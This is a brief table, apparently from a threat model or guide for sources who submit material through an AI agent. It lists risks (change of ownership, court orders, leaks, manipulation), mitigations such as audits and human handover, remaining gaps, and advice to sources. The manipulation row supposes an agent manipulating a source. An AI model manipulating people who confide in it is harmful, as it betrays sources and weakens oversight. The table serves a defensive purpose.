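| Change of owner | Starting the record again after a sale | Sales that nobody announces | Ask the editor who controls the agent, and since when |
| Court order | Collecting less, early deletion, anonymous submission | Orders to preserve data, copies held by the developer | See a lawyer before giving a name |
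| Leak | Deletion, decoy traffic, attested hardware, partly random audits | Computer logs, clues in the documents | Avoid work devices, and ask which details could identify them |
| Manipulation | A human handover, a lawyer who acts only for the source | People can manipulate sources too | Take several days, and show the lawyer the request |
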